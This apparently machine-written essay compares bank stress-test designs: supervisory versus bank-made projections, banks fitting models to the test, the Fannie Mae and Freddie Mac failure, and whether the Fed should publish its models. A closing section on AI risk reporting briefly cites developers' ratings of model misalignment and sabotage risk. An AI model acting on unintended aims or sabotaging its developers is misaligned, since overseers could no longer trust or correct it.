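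The weakness is that the argument starts from the bank's figure, and the bank can choose which differences to defend. It has a reason to defend those that make its projected fall in capital smaller, because the ECB uses that fall to set the bank's Pillar 2 guidance, the extra capital it expects the bank to hold. The guidance is not legally binding, but ignoring it brings closer supervision. The ECB must also spend months on several rounds of questions for each test.

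The EBA has moved partway toward the American design. In 2023 it replaced banks' projections of fee income with figures from a central model, and in 2025 it did the same for net interest income. Banks still project their own credit losses, usually the largest part of the total.

The Bank of England uses both methods. In its main stress test, the largest UK banks submit five-year projections, but the Bank also runs its own models and compares banks with each other. It then decides the final figures and can change a bank's projection without the bank's agreement. It uses the results to help set each bank's individual buffer and the countercyclical buffer for UK lending. In 2024 the Bank ran a test entirely with its own models, without asking banks for new projections. It planned to run the full test every other year from 2025, partly to reduce the work for banks.

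| | Who makes the first projection | What the supervisor's models do | Main use for a bank's capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | The Fed | Produce the result | Binding buffer |
| EU | Mostly the bank | Challenge the bank's result | Non-binding guidance |
| UK | Usually the bank | Inform the supervisor's final figures | Individual buffer |

### Limiting an estimate or replacing it

The output floor overrides a bank's estimate only when it is too low, while the US stress test does not use the bank's forecast, whether it is optimistic or cautious. If the hypothetical bank's own test showed its ratio falling by only 1.5 points, rather than the Fed's 2.8, its buffer would still be 3.4%. If the rule were instead a floor at 72.5% of the Fed's projected fall, the bank would have to use 2.03 points and its buffer would be 2.6%.

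Suppose the bank expected a fall of 4 points, perhaps because it knew of a problem that the Fed's model did not capture. A floor would keep the higher figure, giving a buffer of 4.6%, but the US formula would still give 3.4%. Replacing the bank's estimate with the Fed's removes the reward for understating risk, but it also discards the bank's warning unless supervisors act on it separately.

A floor also works with a standard figure that is only roughly right, because the bank's own estimate is still used to distinguish between risks above the floor. A supervisor that replaces the bank's estimate with its own has to make those distinctions itself. The Fed therefore collects data on individual loans and maintains 21 models, and any error in the models can change a bank's requirement even if the bank's own forecast was correct.

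## How have supervisors' stress tests compared with banks' figures and with later losses?

Replacing a bank's projection with the Fed's helps only if the Fed's is more accurate, or at least less likely to be wrong in the bank's favor. Nobody can check this directly, because the recession assumed in the stress test almost never happens. Economists have instead compared the Fed's projections with the banks' own, and have used the smaller economic changes of ordinary years to test projected losses.

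### The Fed's projections and the banks'

Large US banks have published their own projections for the Fed's scenario since 2013. *Comparing Bank and Supervisory Stress Testing Projections* (2014), by the New York Fed economists Hirtle and Kovner, found that the Fed projected total losses for 18 banks in the first year that were twice what the banks themselves projected. The Fed projected higher losses in every loan category. The gaps were widest for ordinary mortgages and commercial property loans, where the banks projected that losses would rise little or not at all from recent levels.

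| Test | Banks compared | What they projected | Banks' figure | Fed's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 18 | Total loss after income | $96 billion | $194 billion |
| 2015 | 18 | Total loss after income | about $160 billion | about $200 billion |
| 2020 | 8 | Average loan-loss rate | 4.1% | 5.2% |
| 2021 | 8 | Total loan losses | $164 billion | $233 billion |
| 2022 | 8 | Total loan losses | $161 billion | $245 billion |

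The 2015 figures come from *Are BHC and Federal Reserve Stress Test Results Converging?* (2015) on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics. The last three rows, on the eight most systemically important US banks, come from Risk.net's *US banks lowball loan pain, overstate trading hit in Fed tests*, *Loan losses* and *US banks underestimate loan losses in Fed stress test*.

Banks still project lower loan losses than the Fed does. *Five banks lowballed loan losses in latest DFAST* reported that in 2023 only five of the eight banks projected lower losses than the Fed, by $23.3 billion. In 2026, all 20 banks that disclosed their results projected lower losses, according to *US banks more optimistic than Fed on loan losses*.

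The difference in projected loan losses does not always lead to a similar difference in capital ratios. The 2022 loan-loss gap of $84 billion equals about 1% of the largest banks' risk-weighted assets, so on its own it would have moved their capital ratios by about one percentage point. *US banks’ stress-test projections stray further from Fed’s in 2023* puts the average gap in capital ratios at 0.70 points in the 2023 test, more than double the gap in 2021 or 2022. The 2022 gap was therefore less than 0.35 points, so other parts of the banks' projections must have offset most of the difference in loan losses.

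Differences in projected revenue may explain some of the gap between the banks' figures and the Fed's. Covas (2017), in *Fed’s versus banks’ own models in stress testing*, found that over five years the banks' projections of income before tax were on average more pessimistic than the Fed's, mainly because the banks expected less revenue. Covas wrote for The Clearing House, a trade body for large banks. The finding seems to conflict with the totals for 2013 and 2015, perhaps partly because an average across banks gives small banks more weight than a dollar total does. Gaps for individual banks could also be very large. In one test, Wells Fargo projected a loss of $17.1 billion for itself, while the Fed projected a gain of $4.8 billion, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Federal Reserve much more optimistic than banks on stress-test income*.

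Some of the differences had little to do with how risky the loans were. In the years Covas studied, the Fed assumed banks would keep growing during the recession, while the banks assumed they would shrink as customers borrowed less. The Fed also counted loan losses when it expected them, whereas some banks may have counted them only when they wrote the loans off, which can happen after the test's nine quarters end.

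The wish to hold less capital is a weak explanation for why banks project lower loan losses than the Fed, because the Fed does not use the banks' own stress test results to set the stress capital buffer. The Fed also aims to be conservative, so its higher figure is not necessarily more accurate.

### Have banks learned to copy the Fed?

Glasserman and Tangirala (2015) found that the losses the Fed projected for individual banks in 2013 were strongly correlated with those it projected in 2014, although the scenarios differed. A bank could therefore learn a good deal about the Fed's test from earlier results, without seeing its models.

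Banks have made limited use of the Fed's results in their own projections. Between 2013 and 2015, the gap between the banks' and the Fed's projections of total income shrank from $98 billion to about $40 billion, but the gap in loan losses stayed about the same. Liberty Street Economics' *Are BHCs Mimicking the Fed's Stress Test Results?* (2015) then looked at individual banks and found that their revenue projections moved toward the Fed's, but their loan-loss projections followed their own figures from the year before, not the Fed's.

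The gaps between banks' projections and the Fed's have not closed since. The average difference in capital ratios was 1.18 percentage points in 2019, according to *US banks improve stress test projections*. It was smaller in 2021 and 2022 but reached 1.32 points in 2024, which *US banks’ stress test accuracy worsens in DFAST 2024* called the widest in at least six years. Both titles imply that the Fed's figure is correct. The New York Fed economists did not assume this, and they worried more about convergence, because banks that all copy one model will all miss the same risks.

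### Did European banks fit their models to the scenario?

European banks have a stronger reason to project low losses, because supervisors use their projections to set the extra capital they expect each bank to hold. In *Modeling Your Stress Away*, Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, looked for signs that banks had acted on this between the 2014 and 2016 tests. They could not see the banks' models, so they used the detailed loss rates that the EBA publishes to estimate how strongly each bank's projected losses responded to growth, inflation and unemployment. They then calculated what losses each bank would have projected in 2016 with its 2014 model.

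Suppose a bank's 2014 model gives losses of 20 in the 2014 scenario and 26 in the 2016 scenario, for the same loans. The new scenario adds 6. If the bank's 2016 model gives losses of 21 for those loans in the 2016 scenario, the change of model removes 5 of that increase.

Across banks, Niepmann and Stebunovs found that those that stood to lose most from the new scenario also reduced their losses most by changing their models. With the old models, projected losses in the 2016 test would have been higher by 1.7% of CET1 capital on average, and by 15% for the ten banks that benefited most. For a bank with a CET1 ratio of 12%, these differences equal 0.2 and 1.8 percentage points. The average fall in the ratio over the whole 2014 test was 3 points, so the effect of the model changes was small for most banks and large for a few.

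Part of the pattern could be accidental. The 26 in the example is used in both calculations, so if the economists estimated it too high, the new scenario would seem to hurt the bank and the new model would seem to offset the harm. Banks also revise models for good reasons, and the 2016 models predicted actual losses about as well as the 2014 ones, or slightly better.

Other findings are harder to explain as accidents. Each year's models projected lower losses for that year's loans and scenario than the other year's models did. Model changes reduced projected losses more on large portfolios, where the reduction benefits the bank most, and at banks that relied more on the IRB approach. After the results came out, the cost of insuring against default rose more for banks whose projected losses had fallen because of model changes, so investors evidently did not think those banks had become safer.

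Supervisors had reviewed all these projections before publication. They may have focused on the weakest banks, since the models of banks with little spare capital improved more than other banks' models.

### Projected and actual losses in Europe

Niepmann and Stebunovs borrowed their method from Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara (2017), in *Backtesting European Stress Tests*, who used it to check projections against actual losses even though the adverse scenario had not occurred. In simplified form, their equation is:

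log(l / (1 − l)) = a + b × y

Here l is the projected loss rate on a type of loan, and y is an index that combines growth, inflation and unemployment in a country. The term a is the bank's usual level of losses, and b is how sensitive those losses are to the economy. The economists estimated a and b from nearly 6,000 projected loss rates in the 2014 test. They then put the actual economic figures for 2014 and 2015 into the equation and compared the results with the losses that banks reported in their accounts.

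Predicted and actual losses moved roughly one for one. The predictions explained 43% of the differences between actual losses and the test's baseline projections in 2014, and 21% in 2015. The economists found no bias in favor of large or state-owned banks, but estimated losses were too low in countries whose banks were already weak, especially Italy and to a lesser extent Spain. Their equation also missed the largest losses at individual banks, which are the most important ones for a stress test to predict.

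This was an easy test of the projections, because growth in those two years was slightly better than the baseline. It gives good evidence that they responded sensibly to small changes in the economy, but much weaker evidence of how they would perform in a severe recession.

The 2011 test did badly even on this examination. Its projections predicted actual losses less well than those of the 2014 test, and its baseline was too optimistic. Philippon and colleagues attribute the improvement to the ECB, which checked the 2014 results closely, and to new European arrangements for supporting failing banks. Such arrangements matter because a supervisor with no money to fill a shortfall has a reason not to find one. The difference in quality would not have been visible from the number of banks that failed each test, because the results were similar. In 2011, 20 of 90 banks fell short, by €26.8 billion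 in total, and in 2014, 25 of 123 did, by €25.2 billion.

### European banks that passed and then needed rescue

The finance scholar Steffen calls the 2010 and 2011 European tests ineffective, and several banks that passed them needed government support soon afterwards.

Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland passed the July 2010 stress test. By November Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. A stricter Irish test in March 2011 found that the two banks and two smaller lenders needed €24 billion. The 2010 test had greatly underestimated their loan losses, so the models and the loan data behind them were mainly at fault. Bankia, a Spanish lender with many property loans, had a similar problem. It narrowly passed the 2011 test and asked for €19 billion in May 2012.

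Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed the 2011 stress test with a projected capital ratio of about 10%, against a threshold of 5%. Three months later, Belgium, France and Luxembourg broke it up. Dexia depended on short-term borrowing, and its lenders withdrew, partly because it held so much debt of troubled governments. Better loan-loss models would not have revealed this danger, because the test did not cover a loss of funding and its scenario did not include a default by a euro-area government, although Greece defaulted the next year.

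The tests had another weakness in the denominator of the capital ratio, where assets are counted according to their risk weights. EU rules gave member governments' bonds a risk weight of 0%, so a bank could hold large amounts of Greek debt and still report a high ratio. *Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests*, by the economists Viral Acharya, Robert Engle and Diane Pierret, compares official tests with estimates based on market prices. It finds that projected losses matched later losses fairly well, but that the tests required too little capital because they relied on regulatory risk weights. Philippon and colleagues judged the 2011 loss projections less favourably. If either criticism is right, a bank could pass with far too little capital.

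### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 without ever facing a supervisory stress test, so the immediate fault was in the tests' coverage. The Fed uses a bank's average assets over four quarters to decide whether to test it, and Silicon Valley Bank's average passed the $100 billion threshold only in 2021. Under rules the Fed had relaxed in 2019, the bank's first test would have come in 2024.

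Earlier coverage would probably not have helped. The bank had bought long-term bonds when interest rates were low, and their value dropped when rates rose. At the end of 2022, it had about $15 billion of unrealized losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, nearly as much as its $16 billion of equity. The Fed's main scenarios for 2022 and 2023 assumed low or falling interest rates, as is usual in a recession. Falling rates raise the value of bonds, so the test would have made the bank look stronger than it was.

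Even a scenario with rising rates would not have revealed the danger, because accounting and capital rules let the bank leave these unrealized losses out of its capital. The test also does not model runs, such as the one in which depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day.

Supervisors can design a scenario around a new danger, but only one they have thought of. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026) says the Fed's 2023 scenario focused on downtown offices, which had lost tenants since the pandemic. That was a reasonable concern, but it was rising interest rates that hurt banks that spring. In 2024 the Fed examined higher rates and costlier deposits in a separate exploratory analysis, which did not affect capital requirements. The main scenario for 2026 still assumed falling rates, and the Federal Reserve (2026) credited banks with unrealized gains on their securities, though smaller than in 2025.

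### What investors learned

Philippon and colleagues summarize several studies in which share prices reacted to stress test results, which suggests that the results gave investors new information. In 2009 the shares of US banks with capital shortfalls moved by more than overall market movements could explain. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner found unusual movements around many later US announcements, and the results were most informative about riskier and more indebted banks.

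Even the 2011 European test gave investors useful information, according to a study of 51 listed banks by Petrella and Resti. Publishing good data can make a test valuable even if its projections are poor. The 2011 test disclosed banks' government bond holdings in detail, so an investor who thought the scenario too mild could work out the effect of a harsher one.

The strongest case is the first US test. Barr, who was at the Treasury at the time, describes it in *Preserving the dynamism and credibility of stress testing* (2025) as a way to reverse a loss of confidence in the banks. The Treasury's promise to supply missing capital also reassured investors, so the test was only partly responsible for restoring confidence.

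Share price reactions do not show that the projections were accurate. In 2016, shares rose more at European banks whose model changes had reduced their projected losses. Niepmann and Stebunovs think investors expected lower capital requirements and therefore higher dividends. They also cite a study by Bird and colleagues suggesting that the Fed made large banks look somewhat stronger, and poorly capitalized banks weaker, than they were. Investors would react even to distorted results if those results affected how much a bank could pay out.

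### Capital since 2009 and the newest results

The combined CET1 ratio of the tested US banks rose from about 5.5% in early 2009 to more than 12% in 2015. It was 12.8% at the end of 2025, which the Federal Reserve (2026) describes as generally in line with the past decade. Banks can clearly absorb losses better than before the crisis. The tests contributed to this, but stricter Basel minimums came into force in the same years, and nobody can cleanly separate the two effects.

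Recent tests have become easier for the banks. Campbell reports in *Banks cruise through Fed stress tests, earning capital break* that the combined ratio fell by 2.8 points in the 2024 test and 1.8 in 2025. It fell by 1.6 points in 2026. S&P Global (2026) found that the ratio fell less than in the previous test at more than two thirds of the banks. At Citizens Financial, the fall halved from 4.0 points to 2.0.

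The Federal Reserve (2025) attributed much of the 2025 improvement to strong recent profits, which its models carry forward into the imagined recession. Some banks also had unusual trading positions when the Fed measured them in October 2024, which greatly reduced their projected trading losses. Recent earnings raised projected income again in 2026. Safer lending therefore does not seem to be the main reason for the improvement. The income models make the test easier after good years, which works against the Fed's policy of assuming a deeper recession at such times.

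The latest EU-wide test, in 2025, covered 64 banks. Their combined CET1 ratio fell by about 3.7 points over three years, to roughly 12%. Losses were larger than in the previous test, but higher income more than offset the increase. The fall in the ratio was twice that in the American test of the same year, even though European banks make most of the projections themselves. The two tests use different scenarios and time spans, so the larger fall doesn't mean the European test is stricter. But it shows that a test built on banks' own models can produce large losses if the supervisor restricts the method and challenges the results.

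### Checking a forecast for a recession that has not happened

The pandemic came closest to a real trial of the stress tests' projections. Berges and Morales (2020) point out that the European Commission's forecasts in 2020 were far worse than the harshest scenario planned for that year's EU test. The EBA postponed the test. Even if it had gone ahead, actual losses would have been a poor check on its projections, because governments kept many borrowers from defaulting by guaranteeing loans and letting them delay payments.

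An American comparison has the same problem. By coincidence, the market shock in the Fed's 2020 test resembled what happened to markets that March. In *The Fed’s stress-test models are inaccurate. Something has to change*, two advocates for the banking industry treat this as a backtest and conclude that the Fed's trading-loss projections were wrong. But the Fed intervened within weeks to calm the markets, which its test does not assume, so if banks lost less than projected, the reason could be either the intervention or the model.

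Researchers can also test models on the 2007–09 crisis by building them from earlier data only and checking which would have predicted the losses. *On the accuracy of alternative approaches for calibrating bank stress test models* did this with several models, including some that imitate one of the Fed's. A simple single-equation model was by far the most accurate. How well the models fit the earlier data did not indicate which would predict well, so a supervisor could easily have chosen a bad one. *Stress testing and the representative bank model* casts doubt on applying the same equations to every bank, because forecasts from a single industry-wide model differed dramatically from those of bank-specific models and from the banks' actual results.

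A supervisor that used the crisis to build its models cannot also use it as an independent test of them. But it can test the component models on ordinary losses every year. For example, it can put actual unemployment and house prices into its mortgage model and compare the predicted losses with the actual ones. With hundreds of thousands of loans, this would quickly reveal a model that underestimates losses in normal conditions.

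Loss data from mild conditions are not enough to establish how losses behave in a severe recession. Suppose a group of loans loses 0.5% a year when unemployment is 4%, and 0.7% when it is 5%. For each extra point of unemployment, one model adds 0.2 percentage points to the loss rate, and another multiplies the rate by 1.4. Both models fit the two loss rates exactly, but at 10% unemployment the first predicts losses of 1.7% and the second 3.8%. The equation that Philippon and colleagues used is closer to the second, and they found signs that it overstated losses when unemployment was higher than expected.

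Slumps in single regions or countries can help in choosing between such models, because some places have had 10% unemployment while the wider economy was healthy. But these slumps lack part of what makes a general crisis so costly. A bank that repossesses homes in one depressed city can wait for prices to recover or rely on income from elsewhere, while in a national collapse it has to sell at the same time as every other bank.

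## Should a regulator publish the model it checks firms with?

Any stress-test model will underestimate the losses on some assets. A bank that can read the model can look for those assets and buy more of them. Secrecy makes this harder, but it also keeps outside economists from finding the errors. For years the Fed kept most details of its models secret, and in 2025 it published them.

### How a bank could exploit a published model

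Suppose the Fed's mortgage equations use the borrower's credit score and the value of the home, but not whether the lender checked the borrower's income. Two loans of 100 with the same score and home value then have the same projected loss, say 1.5. Suppose also that the lender checked only the first borrower's income, and that the second borrower pays more interest but would lose the bank 4 in a severe recession. A bank that knows the equations can choose the second loan and earn more without needing more capital. It has reported everything accurately, unlike a bank that understates its own probabilities of default.

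In 2016 Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, defended the secrecy of the Fed's stress test models by warning that full disclosure "would permit firms to game the system" (quoted in Leitner and Williams, 2020, *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*). Basel's standardized risk weights have always been open to the same gaming, because every bank can read them.

Publication could also lead banks to make the same mistakes. If ten banks all buy an asset whose risk the Fed's model underestimates, a collapse in its price hurts all of them, and they have to sell into the same falling market. If each had misjudged a different asset, the collapse would hurt only one bank.

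Banks might also put less effort into their own models, since they could learn what they need to know about their capital from the Fed's. Leitner and Williams point out that banks could waste effort under secrecy too, if they build models to predict the test result instead of the risk.

### What secrecy costs

Leitner and Williams analyze whether to publish the model using a mathematical model of one bank and one regulator. The bank can buy a safe asset or a risky one. It knows how the risky asset would perform in a crisis, while the regulator has only a rough estimate from its stress-test model. The bank always prefers the risky asset because it does not bear the full cost of a crisis. The risky asset benefits society only if it would keep enough of its value in a crisis. If the regulator's estimate is below a threshold, the bank fails the test and must switch to the safe asset.

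Let u be the bank's gain from the risky asset, c its cost of failing the test (a fall in its share price, for example), and q its chance of passing. The bank takes the risky asset only if:

q × u − (1 − q) × c ≥ 0

If the regulator reveals its estimate, the bank knows whether a risky asset will pass, so q is either 1 or 0. The bank then buys every risky asset that passes, including those it knows to be bad. If the estimate is secret, the bank has to judge the chance of passing from what it knows about the asset. Better assets are more likely to pass, so the bank avoids the worst ones, though it may also avoid some good ones.

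The invented numbers below show both effects. The bank considers one loan of each kind. It gains 2 from a loan that passes and loses 3 from one that fails. A loan that fails has no value to society.

| Loan | Value to society if made | Chance of passing a strict test | Chance of passing an easier test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | −4 | 20% | 40% |
| Fair | 1 | 50% | 70% |
| Strong | 3 | 80% | 95% |

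Under a strict, secret test, the bank expects to gain 1.0 from the strong loan but to lose 0.5 on the fair loan and 2.0 on the weak one, so it makes only the strong loan. Society's expected gain is then 80% of 3, or 2.4. If the regulator reveals its estimates, the bank makes every loan that passes. The fair loan adds 0.5 to society's gain, but the weak loan subtracts 0.8, so the total falls to 2.1.

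An easier secret test does better than either. The bank expects to gain from the fair loan as well and still avoids the weak one, so society's gain rises to 3.55. Making a disclosed test easier would lower the gain to 1.95, because more weak loans would pass. The paper's first main result is that a regulator that can set the threshold freely should always prefer full secrecy to full disclosure, because it can correct excessive caution by making the test easier.

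### When disclosure is better

Regulators often cannot set the threshold freely. Suppose the strict test is fixed and failing it costs the bank 10 instead of 3. Even the strong loan then has an expected value of −0.4, so under secrecy the bank makes no loans and society gains 0, compared with 2.1 under disclosure.

Disclosure can also be better than secrecy if one threshold has to suit very different banks. Suppose half the banks do not care about failing the test and the other half will not risk it at all. Under secrecy, the first half make all three loans, as they would under disclosure, and the second half make none. The average gain under the strict test is 1.05, half the gain under disclosure, and an easier test does not help. This seems relevant to the US, where the Fed applies the same minimum ratio to Goldman Sachs and to lenders that mainly finance cars.

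The regulator can also disclose part of what it knows, for example by announcing only which assets its model rates very highly. Banks then buy those assets without using their own judgment, but they become more careful with the others, which they infer are less likely to pass. The journal version, Leitner and Williams's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023), concludes that some disclosure may be best if banks have a strong appetite for risk or if capital shortfalls are not very costly.

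Tarullo argued in 2017 that the Fed would have to materially raise minimum capital if it published its models. Leitner and Williams consider this only partly right. If banks have little fear of failing, a secret test has to be very strict to discourage weak loans, so the best threshold can be lower when the model is published.

There is little direct evidence of how much secrecy reduces lending. Leitner and Williams cite a study by Gissler, Oldfather and Ruffino, which suggests that banks made fewer mortgages when they were unsure how regulators would define a qualified mortgage, but that is a different rule from the stress tests. In Leitner and Williams's paper, a bank either passes or fails. Since 2020, a US bank that misjudges the Fed's model has mainly faced a higher stress capital buffer, which is less severe than failing, so secrecy probably creates less caution and less discipline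 than in the paper.

### The case for publication

The first argument for publication is due process. US agencies normally have to publish a draft of a binding rule and consider comments before adopting it. The Fed's models determine how much capital a bank must hold, much as a rule would, but for years the Fed could change them without publishing a draft or considering comments. A bank that challenged its result, as Morgan Stanley did, had to do so without having seen the models' equations.

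Publication also lets outsiders look for errors in a supervisor's model, and such errors affect every bank the supervisor tests. Kupiec, in *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, argues that confidentiality prevents independent checks of the models' accuracy. He uses data from the 2008 crisis to show that inaccurate models could misdirect banks' resources at considerable cost.

The Federal Reserve made both arguments in its 2025 proposal and added that publication would make requirements more predictable. A bank deciding whether to expand its credit card business could calculate how much the new loans would add to its buffer. Investors could also judge a bank's risks better.

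The comments may be one-sided, however, because banks have reason to report only the errors that raise their capital requirements. If the Fed corrects only the errors that banks point out, its projected losses will tend to fall even when every correction is justified. Academics and public-interest groups can look for errors that understate losses, but they have less money at stake and less access to loan data.

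### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

US regulators had published a complete stress-test model once before, for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which together owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home mortgages in mid-2008. A 1992 law required their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), to set a capital requirement based on a ten-year stress test. The test had to be specific enough for anyone with the relevant data to apply it, so OFHEO published every equation and parameter.

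The test took effect in 2002. Three economists, including Joseph Stiglitz, concluded in a paper published by Fannie Mae that the risk of insolvency for companies meeting the standard was "effectively zero". Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac always reported more capital than the test required. The government took control of both companies in September 2008, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

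In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen reconstructed the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had estimated the model on loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. The economists put actual house prices and interest rates into the published equations, so any remaining error came from the model rather than the scenario. For late 2007, the model predicted that about 0.5% of the mortgages would default within two years. The actual figure was about 2%, and it rose to 2.5% in 2008.

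Re-estimating the model every quarter, using only the data available at the time, was enough to cut the errors by about half after 2006. One reason was that the effect of a small down payment on default had grown. In data from before 2000, a borrower with a loan above 90% of the home's value was about four times as likely to default as one with a loan below 60%. By the end of 2008, such a borrower was 16 times as likely to default.

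The next table shows the capital each version would have required for these mortgages under OFHEO's own scenario. The separate legal minimum for guaranteed mortgages was $0.45 per $100.

| Model | Capital needed per $100 in the third quarter of 2008 | When it first exceeded $0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | $0.51 | Third quarter of 2008 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | $1.70 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
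| Re-estimated, with more variables | $3.70 | Near the end of 2007 |

The economists chose the extra variables after the crisis, so the last row benefits from some hindsight. The scenario was also too mild. In it, house prices rose for the first ten quarters and then fell 11% from their peak, while actual prices fell almost 18%. With the actual path of house prices, the most detailed model would have shown a shortfall in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the rescue.

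Even that model would have shown no shortfall for most of the period, because the test covered only loans the companies already had, and more than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 or 2007. The test would have had this flaw whether or not the model was public.

Publication did contribute to the lack of updates. OFHEO had to put changes to the test out for comment, and Frame and colleagues think its commitment to disclose every detail discouraged it from improving the model. OFHEO's political weakness also contributed, and might have made it hesitate to update even a secret model. It depended on Congress for its yearly budget, and the two companies it regulated spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounting, a provision in its initial 2005 budget would have withheld its money until it had a new director.

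There is less evidence that the companies gamed the test. Frame and colleagues say that a fixed, public model would have let them take risks it missed, and the companies did buy more loans with incomplete proof of income. But adding credit scores and loan documentation to the model barely improved its predictions. Local house prices and unemployment made more difference. The companies also had little reason to exploit the test's gaps, because the separate legal minimum was higher than the test's requirement and so determined how much capital they needed.

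The case also shows the risk of relying on outsiders to find errors. Anyone could read the equations, but the companies did not release data on individual loans at the time, so outsiders could not easily run the test on the companies' own mortgages. Frame and colleagues had to use a commercial dataset instead. Outside review of the Fed's models is limited in a similar way, because economists without the banks' loan data can criticize the equations but cannot reproduce the results.

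### The lawsuit and the 2026 rules

On December 23, 2024, the Fed announced that it would seek public comment on its models and scenarios and reduce the volatility of the resulting requirements. Industry groups representing banks such as JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs sued the Fed that month, according to 鲍's article *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. They wanted more transparency and a say in how the Fed made its rules. The suit did not start the reform, which the Fed had already announced, but it may have affected how much the Fed chose to disclose.

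In October 2025 the Fed released the equations, variables and coefficients of its models, along with their known limitations and the alternatives it had considered. It proposed to publish this documentation every year and to respond to substantive comments before making any material change. It also proposed to start the test from banks' September 30 balance sheets instead of their December 31 ones, to leave time for comments on the scenario.

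The Fed also asked whether it should write the models into its regulations. That would have been close to OFHEO's arrangement, which required a new rule for even a modest improvement. The Fed proposed seeking public comment only on material changes. It is also in a stronger position than OFHEO was, because it does not depend on Congress for its budget. It could still end up with outdated models if it treats routine re-estimation as a material change, or avoids improvements that banks would oppose.

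On September 30, 2026, while buffers were frozen until 2027, the Fed adopted two final rules that largely follow the proposal. The public can comment every year on the scenario and on material model changes. Banks with large trading businesses will face two global market shocks instead of one, and each bank's result will use the shock that causes it the larger loss. A bank that has reduced its losses under one shock could still do badly under the other.

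From 2028 the Fed will average the last two stress test results for each bank tested in both years. It chose that date so that the average would include only results from models that had been through public comment. Suppose a bank's results would give buffers of 3%, 3% and 5% in three successive years. With averaging, its buffer would rise to 4% in the third year instead of 5%, and would reach 5% a year later if the next result were also 5%. Averaging makes planning easier but delays the full increase for a bank that has become riskier.

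The Fed expects the changes to reduce the year-to-year volatility of capital requirements by about 50%, with no material effect on total requirements. Averaging results over two years could account for nearly all of that reduction, because it halves the typical year-to-year change if a bank's results vary randomly around a stable level. The Fed could therefore have gained most of the stability without publishing its models.

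The board approved the rules 6–1, as Campbell reported, and Barr again dissented. The Brazilian news site TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* reports his view that the changes will significantly weaken the stress test and the resilience of banks. He fears that the Fed will come to rely on a test that lacks credibility and no longer shows whether the largest banks have enough capital. The Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association said that public participation would make the test more accurate. Neither claim has much evidence yet, because the first test under the new rules will be in 2027.

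### Between secrecy and full publication

The Fed had tried a compromise in 2019. Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020) describes the rules. The Fed gave more information about certain equations and key variables and showed how its models worked on hypothetical loan portfolios, but did not fully reveal the models.

Publishing the method without the parameters gives only limited protection against gaming. A bank that knows credit scores matter, but not how much, cannot calculate its exact requirement, which hinders planning as well as gaming. But it can still exploit the loans with unchecked incomes if it knows that the equations ignore income checks. Banks can also infer some of the missing parameters from past results, which Glasserman and Tangirala found to be fairly predictable.

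Results for sample portfolios are more useful for planning, because they show roughly how much the Fed would expect a bank to lose on a familiar kind of loan. Leitner and Williams warn that banks might then crowd into those portfolios because they can predict the results, and avoid loans that suit their expertise but have less certain results. Using many varied portfolios would reduce the crowding, but each additional one would reveal more about the model.

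A regulator can instead publish the whole model and change the scenario each year. Suppose a bank expects the scenario to have house prices falling by 30% and knows that the model subtracts 10% for selling costs. It could lend 100 against a home worth 159, because the model would project no loss even if the borrower defaulted. If prices fall by 35% in the new scenario, the model projects a loss of 7 on a default. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not face this uncertainty, because OFHEO kept the same path for house prices.

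Changing the scenario does not reveal a risk that the model's equations leave out. If the equations ignore whether the lender checked a borrower's income, a loan with unchecked income looks no worse than other loans, whether house prices fall by 30% or 35%. The regulator has to add the missing variable, so it needs to be able to change the model quickly. Large changes in the scenario also bring back the volatility that banks complain about. The Fed's new guidelines for choosing scenario values make the scenario more predictable, which helps banks plan but makes it easier for them to prepare for the test.

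Christopher Appel, a former Fed official at the advocacy group Better Markets, wants the Fed to stop using its stress test to set capital requirements. In 鲍's account, he wants supervisors to use the test flexibly, to find weaknesses, challenge banks' assumptions and make them fix problems. Banks would then have less reason to game the test and a weaker case for seeing the model in advance. But the Fed would need another way to set the capital buffer, and if it used the same fixed percentage for every bank, the riskiest banks would no longer have to hold the extra capital they must hold now under the test.

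## What could a regulator set beside an AI developer's own risk figure?

In both the output floor and the Fed's stress test, the supervisor's figure measures the same thing as the bank's. The AI equivalent of the bank's figure would be a reported risk figure, the developer's own numeric estimate of the probability or expected size of a specified harm, but developers rarely give one.

### What developers report now

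Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a system card with each new model, describing its tests and their results. The company also rates alignment risk, the danger that a model will act on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, from June, rates this risk "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, compares the model with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model that Anthropic had already rated as very low risk, and notes that Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes the overall rating as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview", an earlier Anthropic model. In September, Anthropic rated the misalignment risk of Claude Opus 5.5 as "low".

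These words show that Anthropic thinks the risk has grown since Mythos Preview, but not whether it has grown by a tenth or tenfold. The company explains its reasoning at length. For example, the sabotage section of its *Risk Report* (2026) argues from experience with earlier models, the incentives that training creates, and the results of tests before deployment. Outsiders can dispute each of these claims, but Anthropic gives no figure that they could compare with their own.

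AI companies also set capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage severe risks. For instance, a developer might promise stronger security once a model can give a beginner real help with a biological weapon. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that such thresholds use capability as a proxy for risk, without an estimate of how likely or severe the harm would be. A bank that reported only the size of its loans would similarly leave out how likely or severe its losses would be.

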